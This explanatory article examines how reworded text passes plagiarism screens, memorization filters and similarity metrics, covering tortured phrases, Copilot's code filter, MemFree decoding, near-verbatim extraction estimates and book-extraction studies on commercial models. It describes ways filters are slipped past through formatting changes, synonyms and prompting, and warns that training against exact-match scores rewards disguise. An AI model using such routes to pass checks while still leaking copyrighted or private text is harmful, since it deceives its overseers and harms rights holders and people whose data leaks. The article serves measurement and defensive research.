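# Surface rewording that passes evaluation metrics while the behavior stays the same

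## What text metrics see and what they miss

Surface rewording changes the words of a text but leaves its substance or origin the same. It matters when testing language models, which write text by predicting one word or word fragment (a token) after another. Testers want to know whether a model recites private or copyrighted material from its training data, whether it has lost knowledge that its developers tried to remove, or whether a machine wrote a given essay. Answering such questions directly takes a lot of work, so testers often use a surface check, which judges a text by its wording, for example by searching it for a known string. A text may pass because the unwanted behavior has stopped, or because different wording disguises the same behavior. People were doing this before language models, and it has been well documented in scientific publishing for years.

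### Tortured phrases

Plagiarism software compares a manuscript with earlier texts and flags shared wording, so an author who wants to copy without getting caught can swap words for synonyms. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021), in *Tortured phrases*, described what happens when software does the swapping and changes technical terms too. They found computer-science papers in which "artificial intelligence" had become "counterfeit consciousness", "signal to noise" had become "flag to clamor", and the statistical method "random forest" had become "arbitrary timberland". A likely source was Spinbot, a free website that replaces words with synonyms, which produced the odd phrases when they fed it the correct terms.

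One of their cases compares an abstract about sorting Turkish tweets by industry with a reworded copy in the Elsevier journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. The original reports five accuracy figures, including 89.97% for banking and 84.02% for football. The copy repeats all five to the second decimal, but replaces accuracy with "exactness rate", banking with "the financial area" and football with "soccer". The later paper lists the original among its references but doesn't indicate that the sentences also came from it. The rewording changed some of the meaning too. In a neighboring passage CNN, short for convolutional neural network, became "Cable News Network".

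The number of affected papers depends heavily on the threshold used. Cabanac later built the Problematic Paper Screener, which searches about 130 million publications every week for known tortured phrases. In the latest published total, from January 2025, Cabanac (2025), *Problematic Paper Screener*, reported nearly 19,000 papers with at least five such phrases each. Problematic Paper Screener's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector*, a results page last updated in June 2026, lists articles with five or more phrases or a single blatant one, and these make up only 3% of all articles with at least one hit. The number with at least one hit must therefore be several hundred thousand, but many of these are surely false positives. For example, "malignant growth" is ordinary English, yet the search for it alongside "cancer" in Problematic Paper Screener's *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature*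 finds 19,626 papers.

Two tortured phrases in a paper are a fairly safe criterion for plagiarism. CNRS News, the magazine of France's national research center, reported in 2022 that at least 98% of the papers that met this criterion were confirmed as plagiarism on reassessment. The number of papers that met it rose from 416 in 2018 to more than 1,500 in 2021. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found tortured phrases in two of 101 sampled papers, which is compatible with a rate of 0.2% to 7% in that field's literature. Publishers are still clearing the backlog. In October 2026, IOP Publishing retracted nearly 100 conference papers, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026), including one that used "savvy lattices" to mean smart grids.

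The screener is also a surface check, and it finds only phrases that somebody has already noticed and put on the list. In *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues ran a second string-matching program, built on the same list, over articles from the publisher Hindawi. The new program flagged only 58% of the articles that the screener had flagged. Of the first 200 results they analyzed, 48 were false positives, which they attributed to faults in the database's indexing and in the screener's queries. Another 52 were false negatives, partly because the new program skipped figures, tables and references. The remaining 100 were "true positives", but this meant only that both programs had found listed phrases in the same article, and a person still has to judge whether anyone plagiarized.

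The list also works only when the rewording is done with crude tools. In Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer* (2026), Cabanac attributes the phrases to "text spinners" that work from a thesaurus, and says he could not reproduce them with language models. A language model asked to reword a paragraph will normally keep the term "random forest" and rebuild the sentence around it, so a fingerprint search will miss the copy.

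### How the metrics work

Most metrics for language models compare an output with a reference text, such as a passage from the training data or an example of a good answer. Exact match, the strictest, is 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, counted in characters, words or tokens. N-gram overlap is the share of runs of n consecutive words that the two texts have in common. Some testers look only at the longest run the texts share.

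BLEU, a metric from machine translation, computes the fraction of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, for each n from 1 to 4. It counts each n-gram at most as many times as it appears in the reference. The score is the geometric mean of the four fractions, multiplied by a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference. If any fraction is zero, the score is zero unless the tester applies smoothing.

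ROUGE-L, a metric from the evaluation of summaries, is based on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Dividing the length of this subsequence by the length of the output gives precision, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives recall. The usual score is the harmonic mean of the two, or twice the length of the subsequence divided by the combined length of the texts.

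The reference sentence "The committee approved the budget on Friday after a long debate" has eleven words. Capitals and punctuation do not count. Changing "long" to "lengthy" lowers exact match to 0, but the word edit distance is only 1, the first nine words still match, and the longest common subsequence is ten words, so ROUGE-L is 10/11. A full paraphrase, such as "Following hours of argument, the panel passed its spending plan on Friday", shares only "the", "on" and "Friday" with the original. ROUGE-L falls to 6/23, and the edit distance rises to 11, the length of the original. The table also includes a version that changes only "approved" to "rejected".

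| Metric | "long" → "lengthy" | "approved" → "rejected" | Full paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Word edit distance | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Longest shared run | 9 words | 8 words | 2 words |
| Shared three-word runs | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 0 of 10 |
| BLEU (no smoothing) | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.26 |

If the original is true, the sentence about a rejected budget is false, yet edit distance and ROUGE-L give it the same score as the harmless synonym. The paraphrase reports the same event as the original but scores close to an unrelated sentence. Exact match gives all three the same score. These metrics correctly measure shared wording, but their scores are misleading when read as a measure of shared content.

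Two other methods come closer to comparing content. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar vectors. Embedding similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths and equals 1 when they point the same way. The paraphrase would typically score far higher here than on ROUGE-L. The version with "rejected" would also score high, because it and the original are both about a committee, a budget and a Friday, and topic weighs heavily in most embeddings. An LLM judge is a language model that receives both texts and a question, such as whether the second conveys every fact in the first. A capable judge will detect that "rejected" reverses the sentence. But its answer varies with the phrasing of the question, and nobody can recompute it by hand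 as they can an edit distance.

Detectors of AI-written text score each text without comparing it to a reference, and the user picks a threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. The true-positive rate is the share of AI texts above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of human texts above it. For example, if three human texts score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three AI texts score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 gives a true-positive rate of two thirds and a false-positive rate of one third. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one. Here the AI text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5.

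A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless. If 2% of human texts score above every AI text and the other 98% score below every AI text, the AUROC is 0.98. But a school that will accept wrongly accusing at most 1% of its honest students has to set the threshold so high that the detector catches no AI text. This is why researchers often report the true-positive rate at 1% false positives, which is closer to what a user needs to know.

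Rewording can move these scores in either direction. Cabanac and colleagues ran 50 abstracts from journals of SIAM, an applied-mathematics society, through a detector that OpenAI had released for its GPT-2 model. None scored 0.9 or higher, but 20% did after Google Translate turned them into Chinese and back. Among 389 abstracts that *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had accepted suspiciously fast, 81% scored that high, compared with 3% of Elsevier articles in general. So the substitutions that helped authors pass one surface check could trigger another, though not reliably. One garbled introduction about football robots scored only 1.5%.

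### Measurement, filter, training target

How much these blind spots matter depends on how people use the score. If they only use it to measure existing text, and nobody changes the text in response, an exact-match count of recited passages will miss only the near copies that the model would have produced anyway.

Filtering a model's outputs with a text metric changes the mix of outputs that users see. Suppose a model, given the first line of a famous poem, recites the rest word for word 90% of the time, recites it with a small slip 9% of the time, and writes something else 1% of the time. An exact-match metric puts copying at 90%, slightly below the true 99%. Now suppose the same metric is used as a filter, and the model tries again until an output passes. Only the altered recitations and the different texts get through, at a ratio of nine to one. Users therefore receive the poem with a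 slip 90% of the time, while exact match on the delivered text puts copying at zero. This happens without any change to the model or any intent to evade the filter.

When a metric is a training target, its score is used to update the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. Many small updates make passing outputs more probable. Any change that turns a match into a miss is rewarded, and in the committee sentence one synonym is enough. A filter can only select among outputs the model already tends to give, whereas training can make a rare slip in wording the normal output. Training can also teach the model to stop reciting, but the exact-match score is the same in both cases.

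Something similar has partly happened with human authors in scientific publishing. The first searches for tortured phrases were meant to measure how far the practice had spread. By 2026, Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions* listed IEEE, Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley among the organizations that apply the screener or its phrase list to manuscripts or published articles. Anyone can download the list, so an author can run the same search before submitting. Cabanac and colleagues had feared from the start that any screening would set off an arms race. Some authors already treat a low plagiarism score as the goal and see nothing wrong with that. Cabanac told Retraction Watch that they defend the odd synonyms as effective for "minimizing direct textual matches with existing literature".

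### What counts as the same behavior

None of these scores can show whether a reworded output is a real change or a disguise. That depends on what harm the check was meant to prevent and whether that harm remains after the rewording.

If a model reveals a private person's phone number, the harm is that a stranger now has it. Writing the digits as words or working them into a rhyme defeats an exact-match check, but a reader can still recover the number. Getting one digit wrong produces a character edit distance of only 1, which counts as a nearly perfect copy, even though the number no longer reaches that person. For personal data, the sensible test is whether a reader could recover the information, and the amount of changed text is a poor indicator of that.

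Copyright is different because it protects expression, meaning the particular words and their arrangement, and not the facts or ideas in them. A model that used to recite a news article and now reports the same events in its own sentences has mostly stopped doing what the publisher objected to, as far as copyright goes. Rewording can therefore be a remedy here, but only if there is enough of it. Replacing one word per line leaves a poem largely intact, and even a close paraphrase can infringe. The law sets no general number of words at which copying ends, so a tester who uses a cut-off such as an edit distance of 10% is choosing a convention and needs to justify it.

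Editing a text doesn't change where it came from. A student who has a chatbot write an essay and then puts it through a paraphrasing tool has still not written the essay. In the passage about Turkish tweets, the effect of rewording depends on the harm. So little of the original phrasing is left that a copyright complaint might well fail. But the case for plagiarism is as strong as it was before Spinbot or a similar tool reworded the passage, because the results and the order of the argument are another team's and the reader takes the sentences for the new authors' own.

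A detector's false-positive rate also depends on what the detector is for. Cabanac and colleagues ran the GPT-2 detector on Google's English translations of 50 abstracts from a Chinese journal, and 36% scored 0.9 or higher. If a journal wants to keep out invented research, flagging a sound study because its authors used a translation tool is a false positive, but the same flag is correct if the journal forbids undisclosed machine-written text.

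## Filters that block exact copies and let near copies through

Copilot, a programming assistant from the code-hosting site GitHub, was one of the first commercial products with a filter against recited training data. It suggests code as a programmer types, and some suggestions repeated public code from its training data. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the filter arrived in June of that year and let users block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring whitespace. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense*, tested whether memorized code still came out with the filter on. They then built a stricter filter to see what even a perfect block on exact copies would miss.

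### What Copilot's filter missed

One test case was a well-known routine from the video game Quake that quickly computes an inverse square root. When Copilot began to reproduce the routine in its original form, the filter stopped the suggestions. But Copilot did produce the routine as commented-out code and, on another occasion, with French variable names. Neither change matters much to somebody who wants the code, because comment marks take seconds to delete and variable names don't affect how a program runs.

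The researchers had to steer Copilot toward those variants. In other cases they only gave it the beginning of a widely duplicated text, and its continuation differed from the original only in a misspelled word, some capitals or the spacing. For example, Copilot reproduced the GNU General Public License, a standard software license, with the last letter of "redistribute" missing. The spacing changes were surprising because GitHub had said the filter ignored whitespace. Ippolito and colleagues suspect that the model had replaced tabs with spaces.

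These individual examples show that the filter could fail, but not how often. To estimate roughly how common such variants might be, the researchers tested GPT-3 and PaLM, general language models from OpenAI and Google. They gave each model the first 100 words of documents it had probably memorized, with either the original or altered formatting. With the original formatting, the later of two GPT-3 versions continued 30 of 42 open-source licenses nearly word for word. It did so for 25 when the prompt was all lowercase and for 13 when it was all capitals. The continuations kept the altered formatting, so a filter that compares raw strings would let them through.

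A better filter could catch many of these cases by lowercasing the text and removing spaces and punctuation before comparing. It would still miss renamed variables and synonyms, and a developer can't list every possible variation in advance.

### How MemFree decoding works

GitHub has not published its exact matching method or Copilot's training set, so Ippolito and colleagues built a filter whose workings they could inspect. The simplest design would check each finished output and make the model try again if it found a match. But a model that is nearly certain of a memorized passage may produce the same passage every time. A check on the whole output also misses a text that starts as a copy and then wanders off. Their method, MemFree decoding, therefore checks every token while the model is writing:

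1. The model proposes its next token.
2. The program joins this token to the nine before it and looks up the resulting 10-gram in a list of 10-grams from the training data.
3. If the 10-gram is on the list, the program sets the token's probability to zero.
4. The model chooses again among the remaining tokens, and the check repeats until a token passes.

Suppose the committee sentence from the previous section is the whole training set, each word is one token, and the filter blocks runs of four. After "The committee approved", the word "the" would complete a blocked run, so the model has to use another word, perhaps "its". It can then continue with "budget on Friday" from the original. The filter now blocks "after", and the model might write "following" instead. The result, "The committee approved its budget on Friday following a long debate", shares no four-word run with the original but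 reports the same event in almost the same words.

Looking up every 10-gram in hundreds of gigabytes of text would be slow, so MemFree uses a Bloom filter, a compact way to store a set. The filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a 10-gram, the program runs it through several hash functions, each of which maps a string to a seemingly random position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a 10-gram, the program computes the same positions and checks the bits there. If any of them is 0, the 10-gram was never added, so the filter never gives false negatives. If all of them are 1, the 10-gram is probably in the set, but the result may be a false positive because other entries can set the same bits.

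The filter needs −N ln p / (ln 2)² bits to store N entries at a false-positive rate p. At the 1% rate that Ippolito and colleagues used, it needs seven hash functions and about 9.6 bits per 10-gram, however long the 10-gram is. They saved more space by storing only 10-grams that occur at least ten times in their training data, because models are most likely to memorize repeated text. For the Pile, a public collection of about 800 GB of text, the filter took up 1.6 GB, which is room for roughly 1.3 billion entries. Storing every 10-gram would have taken 40.5 GB. One processor core did 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds.

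### What the perfect filter let through

The researchers tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, in sizes from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of 30,000 passages from the Pile and compared its next 50 tokens with the real continuation. Without the filter, the largest model reproduced more than 12,000 of the continuations exactly. With the filter, it reproduced four, all of which occur fewer than ten times in the Pile, so their 10-grams were never on the filter's list.

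Similarity to the source fell by much less. BLEU rose with model size without the filter, because larger models memorize more, but stayed around 0.6 for all sizes with it, which still indicates a lot of shared wording.

A 50-token copy can avoid every listed 10-gram by changing only five tokens, the first and every tenth one after it. Counted in tokens, such a copy has a BLEU of about 0.76. An average of 0.6 therefore means that many outputs differed from the source by more than the filter required, either because a substituted token led the model to a different continuation or because the model had never memorized the passage. But some outputs were near copies with only a few tokens changed, and many but not all of these were lists of numbers. In 0.16% of cases the filter raised the similarity by more than 0.1, presumably because a substitute token happened to bring the model back to the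 source text.

MemFree's procedure explains why near copies get through without assuming that the models intend to evade the filter, though Ippolito and colleagues describe them as "cheating" it. When MemFree removes the most likely token, the next candidate is often a trivial variant, such as "&" for "and", a misspelling or a synonym. The text still closely resembles the memorized passage, so the passage remains the most likely continuation. Unlike a filter that only selects among finished outputs, MemFree therefore produces the near copies itself.

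The same gap affects measurements of memorization when no filter is running. Counting a continuation as memorized whenever its BLEU score exceeds 0.75 finds up to twice as many cases as exact match does. Ippolito and colleagues chose this threshold by looking at examples, and they warn that the count can err in both directions. They doubt that a human judge would call every case above the threshold a copy, and they found memorized text below it. The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. Of the two one-word changes to the committee sentence, only the one with "lengthy" scores high enough to count as a copy. The BLEU count is useful as a lower bound on how much exact match misses, but using it to block outputs would be risky because each false positive would suppress legitimate text.

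### The choice of n

A smaller n forces a copy to change more, because at least one token in every run of n has to differ from the source. A copy must change a third of its tokens if n is 3, a tenth if n is 10, and a fiftieth if n is 50. But short runs are mostly ordinary language. Practically every common three-word phrase occurs at least ten times in a collection as large as the Pile, so a filter at n = 3 would block them all. A large n lets ordinary phrases through, but it also lets through unchanged any memorized passage shorter than n, and a longer passage needs very few edits to pass.

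Ippolito and colleagues chose a length of 10 tokens by judgment, and even that blocks some harmless text. The filter blocks the sentence about the quick brown fox and the lazy dog, and also the single word "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious", which the model splits into many tokens. Names cause more trouble in practice. The blocked text included parts of the titles of US laws and of the Beatles album *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band*, which a factual answer may be unable to avoid.

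To estimate the damage, the researchers checked the reference answers of standard benchmarks against the filter. At least one blocked 10-gram appeared in 89% of summaries of US bills and 87% of abstracts of scientific papers. These figures overstate the damage, because only 3.0% and 1.4% of the individual 10-grams, respectively, were blocked, and the Bloom filter blocks about 1% by accident. An answer of 100 tokens contains 91 10-grams, so it has a 60% chance of at least one accidental hit. Most of the hits in the scientific abstracts are therefore probably errors that a larger Bloom filter would avoid. The problem is more serious in other languages, because GPT-Neo's vocabulary is built around English and splits foreign words into many pieces, so ten tokens may cover only a few words. In one Russian task, 43% of all 10-grams were blocked.

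### Later tests on larger models

Two later studies compared MemFree with newer methods. In *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) further trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta on *New York Times* articles so that it would recite them. MemFree cut the longest overlap with a real article from 542 characters to 73, but the edit distance between outputs and articles rose only slightly because most of the text stayed the same. In one output, the filter led the model to write "is forecast to" instead of "is forecasted to" and add an extra space, which made the sentence slightly worse but left it nearly a copy.

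BloomScrub, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, uses a Bloom filter to find copied passages, has a language model rewrite the text, and repeats this until no long quotation remains. If that fails, the system can refuse to answer. Rewriting whole sentences raised the edit distance much more than swapping single tokens did. Without refusals, 11% of responses still contained a quotation of more than 50 characters, and allowing refusals reduced that to zero. Some long quotations are hard to avoid, such as the 62-character full name of a church in the news data. But the rewriting stops as soon as the text passes a string check, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that copying in other words remains an unsolved problem.

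*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) tested MemFree with n between 3 and 10 on models with about 70 billion parameters or more. The goal was to close at least 75% of the gap in copying between each model and one trained only on openly licensed text, measured by an average of six overlap scores, some of which also register near copies. MemFree reached this goal in one of six pairings. In that pairing, only 37% of the factual claims in its test biographies were accurate, compared with 53% for the researchers' own method, which keeps the large model's word choices close to those of the openly licensed one. The test somewhat disadvantaged MemFree because the large models' training data are not public. The blocklist was built from passages retrieved by a search engine, so MemFree may have missed some copying because the right passage wasn't on the list.

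### Filters in current products

Copilot still has the filter, but GitHub (2023) introduced a feature that shows which repositories contain the matching code and under what licenses. Users can now block matches or allow them with references. GitHub compares each suggestion and its surrounding code, in stretches of about 150 characters, against an index of all its public repositories, and refreshes the index every few months. It reports matches for fewer than 1% of suggestions, a figure that excludes the near copies the filter misses.

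GitHub also says that blocking mode hides a suggestion if there is "a match, or a near match". It made the same promise in 2022, when the misspelled license got through. The filter may have improved since, but without a published definition of "near", outsiders can't tell which edits would get past it.

Copilot's coding agent works through whole tasks in the background, so it writes far more code at a time than a single suggestion contains. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), the agent ignores the blocking setting and only highlights matches in its session logs. A company that has turned on blocking may therefore still end up with exact copies in its code unless somebody checks the logs.

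Microsoft, which owns GitHub, sells a separate filter that developers can attach to their own chatbots. Microsoft counts more than 11 words of a song's lyrics or more than 200 characters of a news article as harmful, whether the text is verbatim or "substantially similar". The second criterion is closer to the law, since *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that the test for copyright infringement is substantial similarity. But the filter's coverage is narrow. Its web content category covers only WebMD, and its code index ends on April 6, 2023, so it can't recognize code published on GitHub after that date.

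Under its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, Microsoft defends customers of its configurable AI services against certain copyright claims only if they have put the required safeguards in place. This gives customers a reason to install the required filters even if near copies can pass through them.

Google's Gemini models can stop mid-answer for "recitation", which Google Cloud defines as a response flagged for "unauthorized citations". Gemini 2.5 Pro still reproduced a passage of *The Hobbit* with small deviations from the printed text, as shown in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026).

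## Measuring how much near-verbatim text a model leaks

When Ippolito and colleagues counted near copies, they found up to twice as many memorized passages as they did with exact matching, but they checked only one continuation per passage. Language models usually choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can produce an exact copy, a near copy or new text on different attempts. To know how much a model leaks, a tester needs the probability that a prompt produces either kind of copy. This is easy to compute for the exact copy but very hard for all the near copies together.

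### The probability of an exact copy

The standard test, also used in the MemFree experiments, gives the model 50 tokens from the training data (the prefix) and checks whether it continues with the next 50 (the target). Testers mostly use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so each passage either passes or fails. In 2025, Hayes and colleagues proposed computing the probability of the target instead. To get it, they multiply the probabilities of the 50 target tokens, each given everything before it. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.99, it will reproduce the whole target about 60% of the time. At 0.9 per token, this falls to 0.5%. A single pass over the 100 tokens yields all 50 probabilities, so the model doesn't have to generate any text.

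*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to top-40 sampling, which limits the model to the 40 most likely tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. A passage counts as extractable if its probability is at least 0.001, meaning the model would produce it on average at least once in a thousand attempts.

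One of their examples is a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, tested on Llama 1 13B, an early Meta model with 13 billion parameters. The exact target has a probability of 0.1431, so the model produces it about once in seven attempts. But the greedy continuation, which has a probability of 0.1477, differs slightly from the book, so the standard test records no extraction. Another slightly different version has a probability of 0.0671, and these three continuations alone add up to 0.3579.

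### Too many near copies to add up

Cooper and colleagues define the near-verbatim extraction probability as the total probability of all 50-token continuations within a fixed edit distance of the target. They mostly use a limit of five token edits. With a limit of zero, only the exact copy counts, so the measure is the same as the one above.

It is impossible to compute this total by listing every near copy and adding up the probabilities, because there are too many copies. Llama 1 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 50 × 31,999, or about 1.6 million, ways to replace one token of the 50-token target. For two replacements, there are 1,225 pairs of positions and 31,999² pairs of new tokens, or about 1.25 trillion combinations. Insertions and deletions add more. For example, deleting the first token and adding one at the end takes only two edits but can change the token at every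 position. Checking each copy would also be wasteful, because almost all of them, such as a famous line with "jazz" in place of "the", have practically no chance of appearing.

A tester could instead run the prompt many times and count the near copies. If their total probability is p, the chance of seeing none in M attempts is (1 − p)^M. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs 299 attempts if p is 0.01 and 2,995 if p is 0.001. One hit still gives a poor estimate of p. The standard error, relative to p, is roughly 1/√(Mp), so at p = 0.001 a 10% error requires 100,000 attempts. At that rate, a study of 10,000 passages would need a billion continuations.

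### A lower bound from beam search

Memorized text has a property that makes the problem easier, which is that the model strongly prefers it at nearly every step. Beam search, a decoding method from the 1970s, follows several promising continuations at once and drops the rest. Cooper and colleagues adapt it to top-40 sampling as follows:

1. Starting from the prefix, the program lists the 40 most likely next tokens and keeps the 20 best.
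2. It extends each of the 20 partial continuations by its own 40 most likely next tokens, which gives 800 candidates. It multiplies the probabilities along each candidate and keeps the best 20.
3. It repeats this until the last token, where it keeps all 800 candidates.
4. It discards the candidates that are more than five edits away from the target and adds up the probabilities of the others.

The sum can never exceed the true near-verbatim probability, because the candidates are all different texts, the program computes the exact probability of each, and the only possible error is leaving out some near copies. The search is deterministic, so repeating it gives the same result. It takes about as much compute as drawing 20 random samples.

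For the *Gatsby* passage, the sum is 0.716, so Llama 1 13B writes the passage with at most five edits in at least five of seven attempts, compared with one in seven for exact copies.

So small a search can find so much because high-probability continuations mostly follow the model's top choices, and those are the continuations beam search explores. For a 50-token continuation to have a probability of 0.001, its tokens need a geometric mean probability of about 0.87. A token that is not the model's top choice has a probability of at most 0.5, and ten such tokens would bring the continuation's probability below 0.001. The continuation can therefore depart from the top choice at no more than nine of the 50 steps.

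This reasoning covers single continuations that are fairly likely. If the risk is spread over thousands of very unlikely variants, beam search may drop most of them, and the method does not limit how much it misses. In an encouraging comparison on a single *Gatsby* passage with Llama 2 7B, the bound was about 0.01, which was 89.4% of an estimate from 10,000 random samples. Twenty random samples, which would have taken about as much computation as the search, contained no near copy.

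Cooper and colleagues also describe a version that drops a partial continuation once it can no longer end up within five edits of the target. This is simple if only substitutions count, because the number of mismatches never goes down. With insertions and deletions, a later edit can repair an earlier misalignment, so the program keeps a table of distances between the partial continuation and beginnings of the target of similar length. It drops the continuation only when the smallest distance exceeds five. This often reduces computation and tightens the bound. Both versions compare continuations with the target text, so only a tester who already has that text can use them.

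### How much exact match misses

The largest test on Wikipedia used OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data are public, and 10,000 passages from those data. Cooper and colleagues found the following shares of extractable passages:

| Test | Exact copies only | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Including near copies raises the measured leak rate, as does using probabilities instead of the standard greedy test. Together, the two changes raise it about fourfold. The two probability-based figures come from beam search, so the true rates may be higher. The gap between the tests was smaller for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, so the greedy test becomes less reliable as models grow.

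The results for *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 are more dramatic. The number of sequences that count as extractable only if near copies are included rises from 76 in the 7-billion-parameter model to 1,606 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Much of this 21-fold increase occurs because the larger model has memorized far more of the book. The number of all extractable sequences rose 18-fold, from 240 to 4,324, so the share that exact match would miss grew only from 32% to 37%. The sequences also overlap, so one memorized page can contribute many of them. The published percentages imply about 11,000 test sequences of 100 tokens each, many times more than the short novel could hold without overlap.

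More importantly, exact match can fail badly on a single sequence. Of the 1,606 sequences, 1,289 (80.3%) have an exact-copy probability of zero, because at some point in the target the correct token is not among the model's 40 most likely ones, and top-40 sampling can never choose it. Yet the average near-verbatim probability across all 1,606 is at least 0.086, and the highest is at least 0.863. In one case, the model has a 0.777 probability of producing a continuation that differs from the book only in a space after the dash in "money—that". A tester who relied on exact match would report no risk for this sequence.

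Cooper and colleagues suggest that such differences in spelling and punctuation may come from training on several editions of the book. If so, the model may be reproducing one edition exactly while the tester compares its output with another. No developer had trained these models to avoid exact copies, so such training can't explain the differences. But they show that a model can be almost certain to leak a near-verbatim passage even when its probability of producing an exact copy is zero. A developer who penalizes exact copies in training could see that zero and wrongly conclude that the model no longer leaks the text.

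No fixed factor converts an exact-match score into a near-verbatim one, so a tester has to measure near-verbatim risk for each model and text. For Llama 2 7B on *Gatsby*, the exact copy accounts for about 28% of the near-verbatim probability of the median extractable sequence, and this share falls as Llama 2 grows. For OLMo 2 7B on Wikipedia, the share is 0.03% and rises slightly with model size. For the Pythia models on emails from the energy company Enron, it rises steeply with model size.

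### Whole books from commercial models

Companies that sell access to their models usually don't let users see the probabilities of all tokens, so outsiders have to look for copying in the text itself. *Extracting books from production language models* reports how much of thirteen books four such models reproduced in August and September 2025. The outputs were up to a book long. An exact-match test on a whole book would fail at the first wrong comma, and a limit of five edits would be almost as strict, so the researchers counted long spans of nearly identical text:

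1. A program finds the longest run of words that the book and the output share, then repeats the search on the text before and after it. This gives a list of matching runs in the same order in both texts.
2. It joins neighboring runs if at most two unmatched words separate them in either text and the two gaps differ by at most one word. It then drops all runs with fewer than 20 matching words.
3. It joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words if the gaps differ by at most three, and drops everything with fewer than 100 matching words.
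4. It adds up the matching words that are left and divides by the length of the book.

Suppose an output copies 60 words, changes one, copies 15 more, changes five and copies another 30. The program first joins the 60 and the 15 to make 75, then adds the 30 to make 105, leaving out the six changed words. If the second gap were twelve words long, the program could not join the 75 and the 30, and the output would score zero because neither passage reaches 100 words. The measure also counts repeated passages only once and can miss text that the model reproduces in the wrong order. These choices all lower the score, so a high score is strong evidence of copying, but a low score is hard to interpret.

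For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the results were:

| Model | Share of the book | Longest span, in matching words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 |

The table's figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each model and mostly report the run that extracted the most text. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% is weak evidence of how much of the book it has memorized. That 4.0% is still about 3,200 words.

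Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the other runs yielded 10% of the book or less, and none of the models got past the opening of *The Duchess War*, a romance novel from 2012. The figures would probably be lower for typical books, since the researchers mainly chose books that an open Llama model was known to have memorized well.

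An output can score zero and still draw on the book. Prompted with the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote a scene in which Ser Waymar faces the Others in a dark forest, with the characters and much of the plot of the original but none of its longer runs of words. Leaving this scene out of the span count is correct for measuring how much wording the model copies. But the count can't be used to determine whether the model has learned the story, or whether a retelling is close enough to infringe copyright.

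### Ruling out lucky guesses

A model can produce the right words without having memorized them, which weakens all these measures. Given 50 tokens of an encyclopedia article it has never seen, a capable model may still guess the next few words. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) make this their main objection to much of the research on extraction. They argue that testers have to run the same test on comparable text from outside the training data and count only what scores higher. Earlier studies, including Cooper's own, used such comparisons only as informal checks, if at all.

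In one extreme case, a version of OLMo 2 32B was asked to repeat 50-token passages. It correctly repeated 70.1% of those from its training data and 70.6% of those written later. Someone who tested only the training passages could have mistaken the 70.1% for massive leakage.

The problem also arises in ordinary tests if the target is short. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data with 5,000 from articles dated after the training cutoff. With greedy decoding and a target of only ten tokens, the model reproduced 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones, so predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions. With a 50-token target, it reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and only one newer passage, which contained older text. The usual 50-token target therefore works well for exact copies,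 but studies that count much shorter matches probably overstate memorization.

When the score is a probability, the newer passages can also set the threshold. If a tester accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1% and has 5,000 passages that the model has never seen, the threshold is the fifth-highest score among them. If a passage under test were just another unseen one, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the 5,001, so its chance of beating that score would be at most 5/5,001, just under 0.1%. For OLMo 2 32B and exact copies, the threshold is 0.95 for ten-token targets and 0.0000089 for 50-token targets. The earlier study's threshold of 0.001 was therefore over a hundred times stricter than necessary for exact copies of 50 tokens.

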